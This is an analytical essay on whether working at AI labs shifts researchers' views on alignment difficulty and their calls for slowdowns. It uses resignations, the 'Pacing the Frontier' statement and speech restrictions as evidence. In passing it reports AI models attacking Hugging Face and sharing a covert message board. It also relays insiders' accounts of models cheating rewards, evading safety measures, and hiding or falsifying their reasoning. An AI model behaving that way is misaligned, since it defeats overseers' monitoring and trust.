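There are other possible explanations for the change. OpenAI had changed, and Zarkesh wrote that as Anthropic's competitors came to share many of its concerns, he found his doubts harder to dismiss. He was particularly impressed that OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally keep secret. Anyone still at Anthropic could have seen the same evidence and changed their mind in the same way. His social circle had also changed. He had spent three months talking to employees of other labs, who have their own reasons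 to want Anthropic's critics to think well of them, and those conversations could have introduced a new bias as well as removing an old one.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, the former Anthropic researcher described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there, but had not yet realised how its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. Working there evidently didn't stop him from seeing a problem, though he saw more of it after he left.

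Zarkesh gave up less money by leaving than Coxon did. He had worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, so if Coxon's six-month rule applied to him too, some of his shares had vested. His new stance is also milder than Coxon's. Although he found that his employer had biased him, he doesn't ask for a ban. He wants the labs to agree on a way to slow down together, and he gives Anthropic credit for delaying its next big training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

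### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

People who write down their views before joining a lab make it easier to check later whether those views changed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this unusually thoroughly. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.

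In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He saw the available plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working through it in detail had made him more pessimistic. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic.

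He also took a strict stance, writing that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He supported global restraint to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He had not signed a public statement calling for a prohibition, because he was unsure about its condition that the ban be lifted only with strong public support, but he said he still might.

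Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite these views. He argued that frontier labs can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models and sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic. He also thought he could do good there even if the company as a whole did harm. He gave some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so writing better instructions may not help much.

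Carlsmith expected his job at Anthropic to put pressure on him. He wrote that the company might be an echo chamber, that people easily absorb the views around them, and that holding shares could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him and to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he would not promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but if he becomes calmer about alignment, no one will be able to tell from his record whether he learned something or adapted to the people around him.

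Carlsmith gained financially from his move, whereas Coxon lost money by his. A critic told Carlsmith that someone who helps to evaluate an AI system should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith agreed that there was a conflict, but planned to accept the shares if he stayed long enough to receive them. He cited the donations he could make, his own security and his family, and said he might give the shares up later. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought that their colleagues and the status of the job biased them much more than their shares did. If that is typical, declining shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

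The clearest sign so far of Carlsmith's views since the move is Claude's constitution, which he helped write and Anthropic published in January 2026. The constitution acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Carlsmith had written something similar in November, but he also said that such a world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet. Because several people wrote the constitution on Anthropic's behalf, its milder wording is little evidence of whether he had changed his mind.

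Carlsmith's earlier work also shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In April 2021 he estimated a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022, while still in the same job, he had raised this to more than 10%. A researcher who compared the 2021 figure with one from his time at Anthropic would attribute this increase to the new job, even though it happened years earlier.

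### What changed in each case

| Person and move | Before the move | After the move | What it cost or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, April 2024 | 2021 and 2023: expected very fast progress | June 2024: 70% chance of catastrophe. October 2024: asked for transparency | Put most of his family's wealth at risk, but OpenAI dropped the threat |
| Ngo, left OpenAI, November 2024 | 2021: more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky | November 2024: less trust that his work there did good | Gave up his job while his team was closing |
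| Zarkesh, left Anthropic, about August 2026 | As recalled later: joined because he thought Anthropic was sincere and careful | November 2026: doubted that Anthropic did more good than harm, trusted rivals more, wanted a joint slowdown | Gave up future pay, but probably kept some shares |
| Coxon, left Anthropic, September 2026 | As recalled later: slow to take in the danger emotionally | September 2026: wanted labs to slow down, possibly a temporary ban | Gave up all his Anthropic shares, kept his OpenAI shares, gained a huge audience |
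| Carlsmith, joined Anthropic, November 2025 | November 2025: double-digit risk, supported global restraint | January 2026: co-wrote a constitution with a milder version of the same concern | Gained pay and the prospect of shares |

Zarkesh's beliefs changed the most after a job change, though they were beliefs about companies. Ngo lost some trust in OpenAI, but this happened before he left. For Coxon, and probably for Kokotajlo, resigning mainly changed what they said in public. However, Kokotajlo had already been open about his forecasts while at OpenAI, and Coxon's fears had also grown over time. There is no clear evidence that Carlsmith's beliefs or speech changed, but he has had only about a year in the job.

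These cases count against the claim that a lab salary makes people think alignment is easy and that losing it makes them think alignment is hard. They give some support to the subtler claim that a job affects how people see their employer and its competitors.

### Why leavers mislead

People who resign in protest are a very unusual sample, because a change of view often led them to resign. Imagine a lab with 100 employees where, in one year, 15 become more worried about AI and 15 become less worried. Five of the more worried employees resign and explain why, while nobody resigns because they became less worried. Journalists would then meet five former employees who had all become more worried, even though the average employee's view had not changed.

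People who leave may also reinterpret their past, since cognitive dissonance affects them just as it affects people who stay. Coxon said that the dangers of his work were easy to see "with the benefit of hindsight", but someone who has just given up a good job has a reason to see those dangers. Zarkesh grew more convinced after leaving that his doubts were right. He may have learned a lot from his hundreds of conversations, but someone who had been wrong to leave would be tempted to conclude the same thing.

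Becoming a critic also has rewards. Coxon's post got more than 90 million views in less than a day. Within a month he was due to testify at a hearing on AI at the request of the speaker of New York's City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He also hoped to explain the future of AI to the public, as the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, had done. His audience, and perhaps his next job, now depend on people taking his warning seriously, and if he later decided that Anthropic had been right, he would have to say so publicly.

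These rewards arrive after the resignation, so they better explain why a critic's views might stay fixed than why the critic left. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected his resignation letter to spread so widely or to bring invitations from podcasts and news programmes. He left in February 2026. By September, after several such departures, a researcher who resigned could more easily have predicted the attention.

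People who stay and keep their views usually leave no record of it. Zarkesh points out that few people leave Anthropic, so almost everyone who could provide evidence about the effects of working there is still employed there. Hubinger and Marks did speak up, but in response to Coxon's resignation. Marks also wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. If that's right, long service doesn't seem to reassure people, although the earliest recruits were probably more worried than later ones when they joined.

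### How many cases would be enough

Five leavers are too few to draw a conclusion from, even if all five changed their views in the same direction. If leavers were equally likely to become more or less worried, all five would become more worried only about once in 32 times. But selection could produce that result every time, as in the example of the 100 employees.

A proper study would compare people who move with people who stay, because events such as the attack on Hugging Face change everyone's views at once. Suppose the change in people's estimates of the chance that alignment fails between two interviews has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, whatever their job. By the statistical standard used for the surveys, detecting an extra 10-point shift among leavers would take about 63 people who left labs and 63 who stayed. A 20-point shift would take 16 in each group, and a 5-point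 shift about 250 in each. Studying moves into labs as well would require two more groups of the same size. Detecting a 10-point shift would then take about 250 people in total, with dated statements from before and after.

Two statements per person can't show whether the belief or the job changed first, but a third would help. If someone's estimate is 20% a year before leaving, 50% in their last month and 50% a year later, the change in belief probably caused the move. If it is still 20% in their last month and rises to 50% a year later, the move probably caused the change in belief, or at least exposed them to something new.

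Job changes that people didn't choose would be even better evidence. Ngo began looking for other work when OpenAI wound down his team, so he left partly because of a decision by others, though also because of his own doubts. Layoffs, team closures and fixed-term government posts all move people for reasons that have little to do with how hard they think alignment is. A dozen well-documented cases of this kind might be more informative than 60 resignations in protest.

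Some of the data may already exist, because some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have presumably changed jobs. If one in ten of its 339 experts did so each year, there would be about 34 moves a year, with many dated forecasts before and after each. Most of those moves would not be into or out of a frontier lab, so the organisers would need to recruit more lab staff. They would also need to ask everyone regularly how hard they think alignment is.

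## People with the same employer who take different stances

A shared employer can't explain why some staff want to slow AI development and others don't. If the staff who think alignment is harder also ask for stricter measures, that supports the view that beliefs about difficulty explain advocacy. The largest source of evidence is a statement that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed in the summer of 2026.

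### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means to slow everyone down together don't exist. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

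The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, made this clear on the day. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, wrongly reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Anyone who counted every signatory as a supporter of a slowdown would misclassify many of them.

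The statement had 1,134 signatories by the end of launch day and 1,224 a day later. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded 1,324 in early August, and Nolan put the figure at just over 1,300 in September. About 86% of the August signatories had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests the organisers collected most of the names privately.

Amodei signed, along with at least four of Anthropic's other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, also includes Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. On launch day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter,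 withheld their names.

### Why signing was most common at Anthropic

The AI researcher Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. He counted signatories by searching the statement's website for each company's name, and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Company's response |
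|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement, and its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Did not immediately respond to CNN |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's.

They may simply be more worried. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better. Even if he is right, people who were already worried may have chosen Anthropic, or staff may have become worried after joining. Anthropic had published research on recursive self-improvement a month earlier and said it pointed to the need for tools to pace development, so its employees had already heard the argument from their employer.

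Signature rates alone can't show how worried employees are. Suppose only worried employees signed. If one in five of them signed at each company, 49% of Anthropic's staff are worried, compared with 17% of OpenAI's. If instead half the staff at each company are worried, about 20% of the worried employees signed at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and the companies differ only in how willing those employees were to sign.

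Amodei's signature may have made his staff more willing to sign, since it showed them that signing was safe and perhaps expected. Altman is not among the leading OpenAI signatories that Mowshowitz lists, but two of the company's most senior researchers are, so OpenAI's employees also had an example to follow. If hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed before Amodei did, his signature can't have been their reason, but the published list gives no dates.

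Company endorsement is a poor explanation for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Endorsement could explain part of the gap between those two companies and Google.

The staff totals may also be a problem, because they include salespeople, recruiters and support staff. If only technical staff signed, and they were equally willing to sign at both companies, they would have to make up 2.9 times as large a share of Anthropic's workforce as of OpenAI's, for example 87% against 30%. That is hard to believe of two companies with such similar businesses. Some non-technical staff also signed, including recruiters and account executives at Anthropic and sales staff at OpenAI.

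Google's rate is less reliable. The figure of 10,219 is far too low for all of Google, so it presumably covers mainly DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. So DeepMind's own rate is probably below 1.9%.

Where someone worked is a weak guide to whether they signed. Across the three companies, employer accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who signed (the variance between company rates divided by the total variance). No single fact can account for much of the variation in something that only 4% of people did, and the figure would have been only 16% even if all 1,095 signatories had worked at Anthropic. But nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign a statement that their company and its chief executive both supported, and sharing an employer can't explain why they differed from the tenth who did.

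### Different reasons for the same signature

A signature shows little about how hard someone thinks alignment is. Mowshowitz points out that the statement's wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, though Nate Soares thought it was too soft. The 70 comments signatories left on launch day are more informative, and akrolsmir copied them all.

At OpenAI, Leo Gao wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

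Their colleague Vie McCoy signed too, but wrote in a separate post, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight to make sure any pause would end. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors continued. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

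Carroll and McCoy differ in the way we would expect if beliefs about alignment's difficulty explained their stances. Carroll fears that efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment may fail to keep up with new models. McCoy thinks alignment needs continual investment, and hopes that people and many superintelligent AIs will live side by side. But Moore objects to slowing down alone because of rival countries and companies, and he could hold that view however hard he thought alignment was.

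Anthropic employees differ as widely. Jeremy Hadfield did not believe the current pace of AI progress was dangerous yet, but signed because it might become so. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, wrote that nobody yet knows how to keep AI smarter than people under human control, and called trying to build it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately, while Grace Atwood wanted the industry to put more of its effort into safety without doing less research overall.

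Google's signatories included Danny Sawyer, who thought trying to pace AI without careful planning could do more harm than good. Swante Scholz worried that Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team working on how people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, called oversight "a tractable problem" but wanted more time to make it reliable. So someone fairly optimistic about the technical problem can still want a way to slow down.

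These comments come from only 6% of the launch-day signatories, and few of the writers say directly how hard they think alignment is. Employees who opposed the statement aren't included, so opinion inside each company must vary more than these comments show.

### High estimates of the risk without a call for a ban

People outside the labs disagree about policy just as much, even when they share the same fears. Soares wants governments to forbid superintelligence. Mowshowitz writes that if superintelligence arrives while humanity cannot steer its own future, people will lose control and probably die soon after. But until the attack on Hugging Face, he opposed forcing the labs to slow down for the sake of it, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He wanted governments to prepare and labs to move more of their resources into safety.

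Scott Alexander took a similar position in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He did not think the world had reached the point where it could wait no longer, but he expected a slowdown to take so long to arrange that the work had to start before then. Daniel Kokotajlo's first public demands were also mild, despite his 70% estimate.

None of these four men works for a lab, and all of them take the risk of catastrophe very seriously. Mowshowitz and Alexander differ from Soares mainly about timing and about which tools would work. So believing that alignment is very hard does not commit anyone to campaigning for a ban straight away. Independent writers may still have a motive to avoid calling for a ban, since it could put off their readers and contacts at the labs. But Mowshowitz's and Alexander's explanations make sense without that motive.

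The attack on Hugging Face also allows a small test of what happens when people's beliefs change but their jobs don't. Mowshowitz wrote afterwards that OpenAI in particular might need to halt work to solve "some severe misalignment problems", and that the attack strengthened the case for other labs to check whether they should do the same. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he described the further discovery that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what was in effect a message board. He thought many people had rightly become far more alarmed, given what they had believed about how hard alignment is and about the labs' safety practices.

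His own shift is good evidence that new information about alignment can change what someone asks for within days, with no change of employer. But McCoy, who also concluded from recent events that alignment needed more resources than people had thought, still opposed stopping. Any change of stance after the attack could also partly reflect politics, because the incident made officials more likely to listen.

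### When staff and employer disagree

OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so its employees could sign without contradicting the company. Some OpenAI employees did have to contradict it to sign an earlier letter, from September 2024, supporting SB 1047. This California bill would have regulated the most powerful AI models and protected employees who spoke up about risks. OpenAI opposed it, saying that it would slow innovation. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that companies could feasibly test whether their models might cause severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The governor vetoed the bill.

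The number of signatures overstates how much open dissent the letter contained. Former employees, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI, could sign without defying their current employer. Anthropic's staff weren't contradicting their company either, since Anthropic considered the bill good on balance. The clearest dissent came from signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

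The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had nearly ten times as many signatories by the end of its first day as the 2024 letter. The letter supported legal duties that OpenAI opposed, while the statement had two labs' backing and did not ask for binding rules. We would expect this increase if employees sign more readily when their employer approves. But the labs had also grown, and greater worry could have produced the same increase, because AI had become far more capable and two OpenAI models had just attacked another company.

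A company that supports a general statement may still resist specific rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained about OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require. An OpenAI employee who wanted mandatory audits and one who opposed them could both have signed the July statement without disagreeing with their employer.

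*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, provides the clearest link between colleagues' stances and their beliefs about how hard alignment is. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Researchers have not found a technical way to control these models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others are not convinced and say that companies should stop training new models entirely.

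People at the same two companies disagree about whether to stop, and those who want to stop are the ones who doubt that alignment can be solved. This is almost exactly what the difficulty explanation predicts.

Mills's sources gave technical reasons for their worry. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

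Mills does not say how many people are in each camp, and employees who describe internal disputes to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Some may also have first wanted training to stop for another reason, such as distrust of their bosses, and become more pessimistic about alignment as a result.

The employees also disagree with their companies less than the story's headline suggests. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security work. It disputed that keeping a model inside the company makes it safe, which counts against the position of insiders who would keep building stronger models but stop releasing them. The sharper disagreement was about trust. Staff who understood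 what releasing these models could mean told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

### Job role and seniority

These disagreements show that an employer doesn't determine what its staff want. They are weaker evidence that beliefs about alignment cause the differences, because colleagues have different jobs, which could influence both their beliefs and their stances.

A hypothetical lab has 100 safety researchers, 80 of whom think alignment is very hard, and 100 product staff, 20 of whom do. In this lab, 60% of the safety researchers and 20% of the product staff want to halt development, regardless of their views on alignment. Across the lab, 52% of the people who think alignment is very hard want a halt, compared with 28% of everyone else. A researcher who surveyed the whole lab might attribute this 24-point gap to belief, although belief makes no difference within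 either team.

Safety researchers sometimes behave differently from their colleagues. In November 2023 about 90% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling for the board to bring back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Nine of the employees had co-written a paper on interpreting AI models, and only five of them signed. Nine people are too few to show much, but the example suggests that a person's role could matter a good deal.

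Role doesn't fully explain who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though. Olson counts roughly 373 safety staff and Trask counts 1,095 signatories, so even if all the safety staff signed, about two-thirds of the signatories had other jobs. Some of them build the models, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic and signed because he thought a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities might be dangerous for society. Clyde, who does similar work at OpenAI, called for stronger action than many safety researchers did.

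Seniority is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most of Anthropic's founders signed, compared with about a tenth of its staff, and Mowshowitz noticed that the best-known people at the labs were much more likely to sign than the average employee. That fits the claim by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that more senior employees are more concerned. The organisers may also have tried hardest to recruit famous people, since they attract the most attention.

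Some of Mills's sources felt instead that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both views could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and the others meant the people who run the business. Senior researchers see more of what the strongest models do, and many joined when their lab was smaller and more worried about safety. They may also find it easier to speak freely, and they usually own more shares. Comparing people on the same team who joined in the same year would remove some of these differences, but even they might have seen different test results.

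## What employment rules and access to policymakers keep people from saying

Signatures, comments and interviews record only what people are willing to say. Contracts, colleagues' disapproval and the need to keep officials' attention can each make people's public statements differ from their private views, and outsiders may mistake this for a difference of opinion.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

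OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post about reporting by the news site Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement in 2024, risking shares worth nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

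Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat to do so. A few days later, Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that he and other senior executives had signed leaked documents containing the threat. This suggests that he did know, though he may have signed them without reading them. OpenAI then promised never to cancel vested shares and released former employees from the ban on criticism.

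While the agreement was in force, outsiders could learn very little from a former employee's silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people leave a lab and five of them are worried about its safety. If they are free to talk and four of the worried people do, only one of the six who stay silent is worried. If the agreement leaves just one person willing to talk, four of the nine who stay silent are worried. Former employees couldn't mention the agreement, so nobody outside could tell which case applied.

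Google DeepMind has used a similar clause in its employment contracts, banning staff from disparaging Google for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that dozens of staff discussed the clause internally, some of them comparing it to Orwell's *1984*. By November 2026 Google had begun leaving it out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open discussion of safety.

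Such a clause can frighten people even though a court might refuse to enforce it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She had been prepared to lose her job, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of a lawsuit from Google was different. She criticised the company anyway. A Google executive has since told British staff that the company won't enforce the clause against people who speak out after leaving, but that does little for a current employee who wants to criticise Google's safety work.

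### Opinions are easier to share than evidence

Confidentiality rules restrict facts more than opinions. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers these employees feared were not illegal.

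In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Neither side has said publicly what else it included or who received it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the state probably shouldn't protect disclosures to those groups or the press.

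The firings therefore don't show that OpenAI punishes opinions. One of the three had been its technical contact when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, so sharing some things with outsiders was part of his job. Colleagues who can't tell exactly how he and the others broke the rules have a reason to share much less than the rules allow.

Under these rules, a researcher can post that an unreleased model frightens them, but usually can't publish the test result that frightened them. Readers therefore can't check whether the warning is hype or whether the company is playing the danger down.

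Papers and official blog posts also go through company review. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to pass review. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. This is anonymous testimony about one company, and it is hard to check because papers that nobody started leave little trace.

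The researchers whom labs most fear losing have much more freedom to speak. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes mostly loose rules on what they may post, and pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars for a few. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

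OpenAI said its policies follow from what it sees in its technology, and Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash, so the staff may be taking too much credit. Still, a famous researcher who says nothing has not necessarily been silenced, though it's more reasonable to suspect this of a junior one.

### What Neel Nanda says he can say

Neel Nanda gave the most detailed account of these pressures by a current employee in September 2025, in an online discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. That post, by Buteau and Bagiński, urged lab staff who privately favour a ban on AGI to say so publicly.

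Nanda expected large companies to allow interviews only by employees they trust not to produce an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Someone who ignores the rules will probably lose permission to do media work, and might lose their job only if they repeatedly defy the rules on prominent programmes. A blunt post on social media matters much less. Employees can say more if they use jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI escaping from its data centre.

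He said he tries to say only true things in interviews and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He accepted that some listeners to a recent podcast might draw wrong conclusions about his views, and advised people to assume that anyone representing a large company is "not fully speaking their mind". Much of this was his general picture of how big companies behave, and he gave no example of Google disciplining anyone.

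His main worry was that senior people would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers, which would make it harder to persuade them to adopt safer methods. He thought this had already happened to some extent. He was less worried about losing his job, since firing a safety researcher for speaking out would create a martyr.

Nanda also disagreed with the ban itself. He doubted that governments would agree to one or carry it out well, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every plan based on current methods was doomed. His reasons for not campaigning for a ban thus included a belief about alignment, a judgement about politics and concern about his position at work. He added that he would probably have kept quiet even if he had agreed with the post, so nobody could have inferred his view of a ban from his silence. His explicit statement that he disagreed is much better evidence.

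A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which he still felt at OpenAI even when he hardly cared whether he stayed. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. He said so regularly at work and didn't find that it hurt him socially, though he expected other labs to be less tolerant.

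Keeping quiet to preserve influence is worthwhile only if the influence exists. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the departing researcher turntrout describes spending months trying to change the company's approach to military contracts internally. He says that managers left his proposal unaddressed until Google had signed the deal. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Curi had criticised their company publicly, and they had more success.

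### Whether lab staff who want a ban should say so

Buteau and Bagiński argued that a lab employee can say "I would rather we all stopped" and still keep building AI until everyone does. If each person who wants a halt hides it, each will conclude that nobody else would join in, and no agreement can start. Speaking up also takes some sacrifice, so it is a better sign of sincerity than a private assurance.

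They thought it odd that such a statement seemed disloyal. An employee who wants a rule for every lab isn't asking their own lab to fall behind, as they would be if they pressed only that lab to slow down. But Buteau, who writes as Ishual, described friends at labs who accepted this logic and still expected to lose standing with their colleagues, or even be fired.

Some people replied that they simply did not want a ban. One OpenAI employee took the danger of superintelligence seriously but thought it very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. He opposed a pause because it would delay AI's benefits, though he would gladly support a ban specifically on dangerous superintelligence. Another participant opposed a ban but wanted labs to let employees argue for one.

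Some people who favoured a slowdown thought it was too early to call for one. One had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but now considered that call premature. The argument was that a pause would probably be short, so it would do more good once there was clearer evidence of misalignment and AI systems could do some of the alignment research. Calling for a pause too soon could use up the political will for one.

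Nanda objected that a few more voices would change nothing, because Geoffrey Hinton and other eminent scientists had already issued warnings and policymakers would still see experts on both sides. Nate Soares answered that lab staff could tell policymakers something new. In his view, officials hear that AI is risky, see the people building it carry on, and conclude that those people can't really mean it. He wanted employees to say that they were racing only because others were, and that they would prefer someone to stop them all. He thought alignment researchers should consider leaving a lab that forbade even a passing remark of that kind.

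Soares's argument is strong for people who really do want a ban, but it doesn't apply to people like the OpenAI employee above, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart by counting who stays quiet. Buteau and Bagiński also wanted the AI safety community to praise staff who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't. One critic objected that this norm would push people into statements more extreme than their beliefs. Buteau and Bagiński said they only wanted honest statements, but if friends and future employers reward one answer, some people will give it insincerely, which would create a public–private gap in the opposite direction.

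### Fifty employees or 1,224

Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, made the kind of statement Soares wanted. Soares agreed that 50 might be difficult, but thought a dozen respected people making it at one lab would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say.

Ten months later, in July, 1,224 lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the day after its launch, more than 24 times Nanda's figure. But his prediction was about employees asking governments to stop every lab, including their own. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less, and some signatories opposed stopping, so his prediction remains untested.

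Nanda himself signed, writing that coordinating a change of pace would be hard and need preparation, so "ensuring there's the *option* is obviously good" (quoted by Mowshowitz). This is compatible with everything he had said in 2025, so his signature is not evidence that he had been hiding a wish for a ban.

Leo Gao of OpenAI moved further, at least in his wording. In September 2025 he said that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. By July 2026, still at OpenAI, he was saying that they "must". He had also said in 2025 that he had been loud about his views for a long time, so the change looks more like growing alarm than a new willingness to speak out. The labs' endorsement may have made the stronger wording easier to use.

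### Modest requests and blunt ones

People who have no employer to fear may still hold back to keep their access to officials. For years, most discussion of AI safety took place in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. An adviser with that kind of access has to decide how much to ask of policymakers.

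Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban would be worth 100 points and a testing law 10. If asking for the ban has a 3% chance of success and asking for the testing law has a 40% chance, the expected values are 3 and 4, so asking for the testing law is better. Now suppose that asking for the testing law also leaves officials thinking the danger is modest, which cuts the chance of a later ban from 10% to 8%. That reduces the expected value of asking for the testing law by 2 points, from 4 to 2, so asking for the ban is better.

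A two-point change in a probability that nobody can measure was enough to reverse the answer. The value of a ban also depends on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable might give a ban a value of 20 points, or a negative value, and would then clearly prefer the modest request. So a preference for modest tactics can follow from a belief about alignment.

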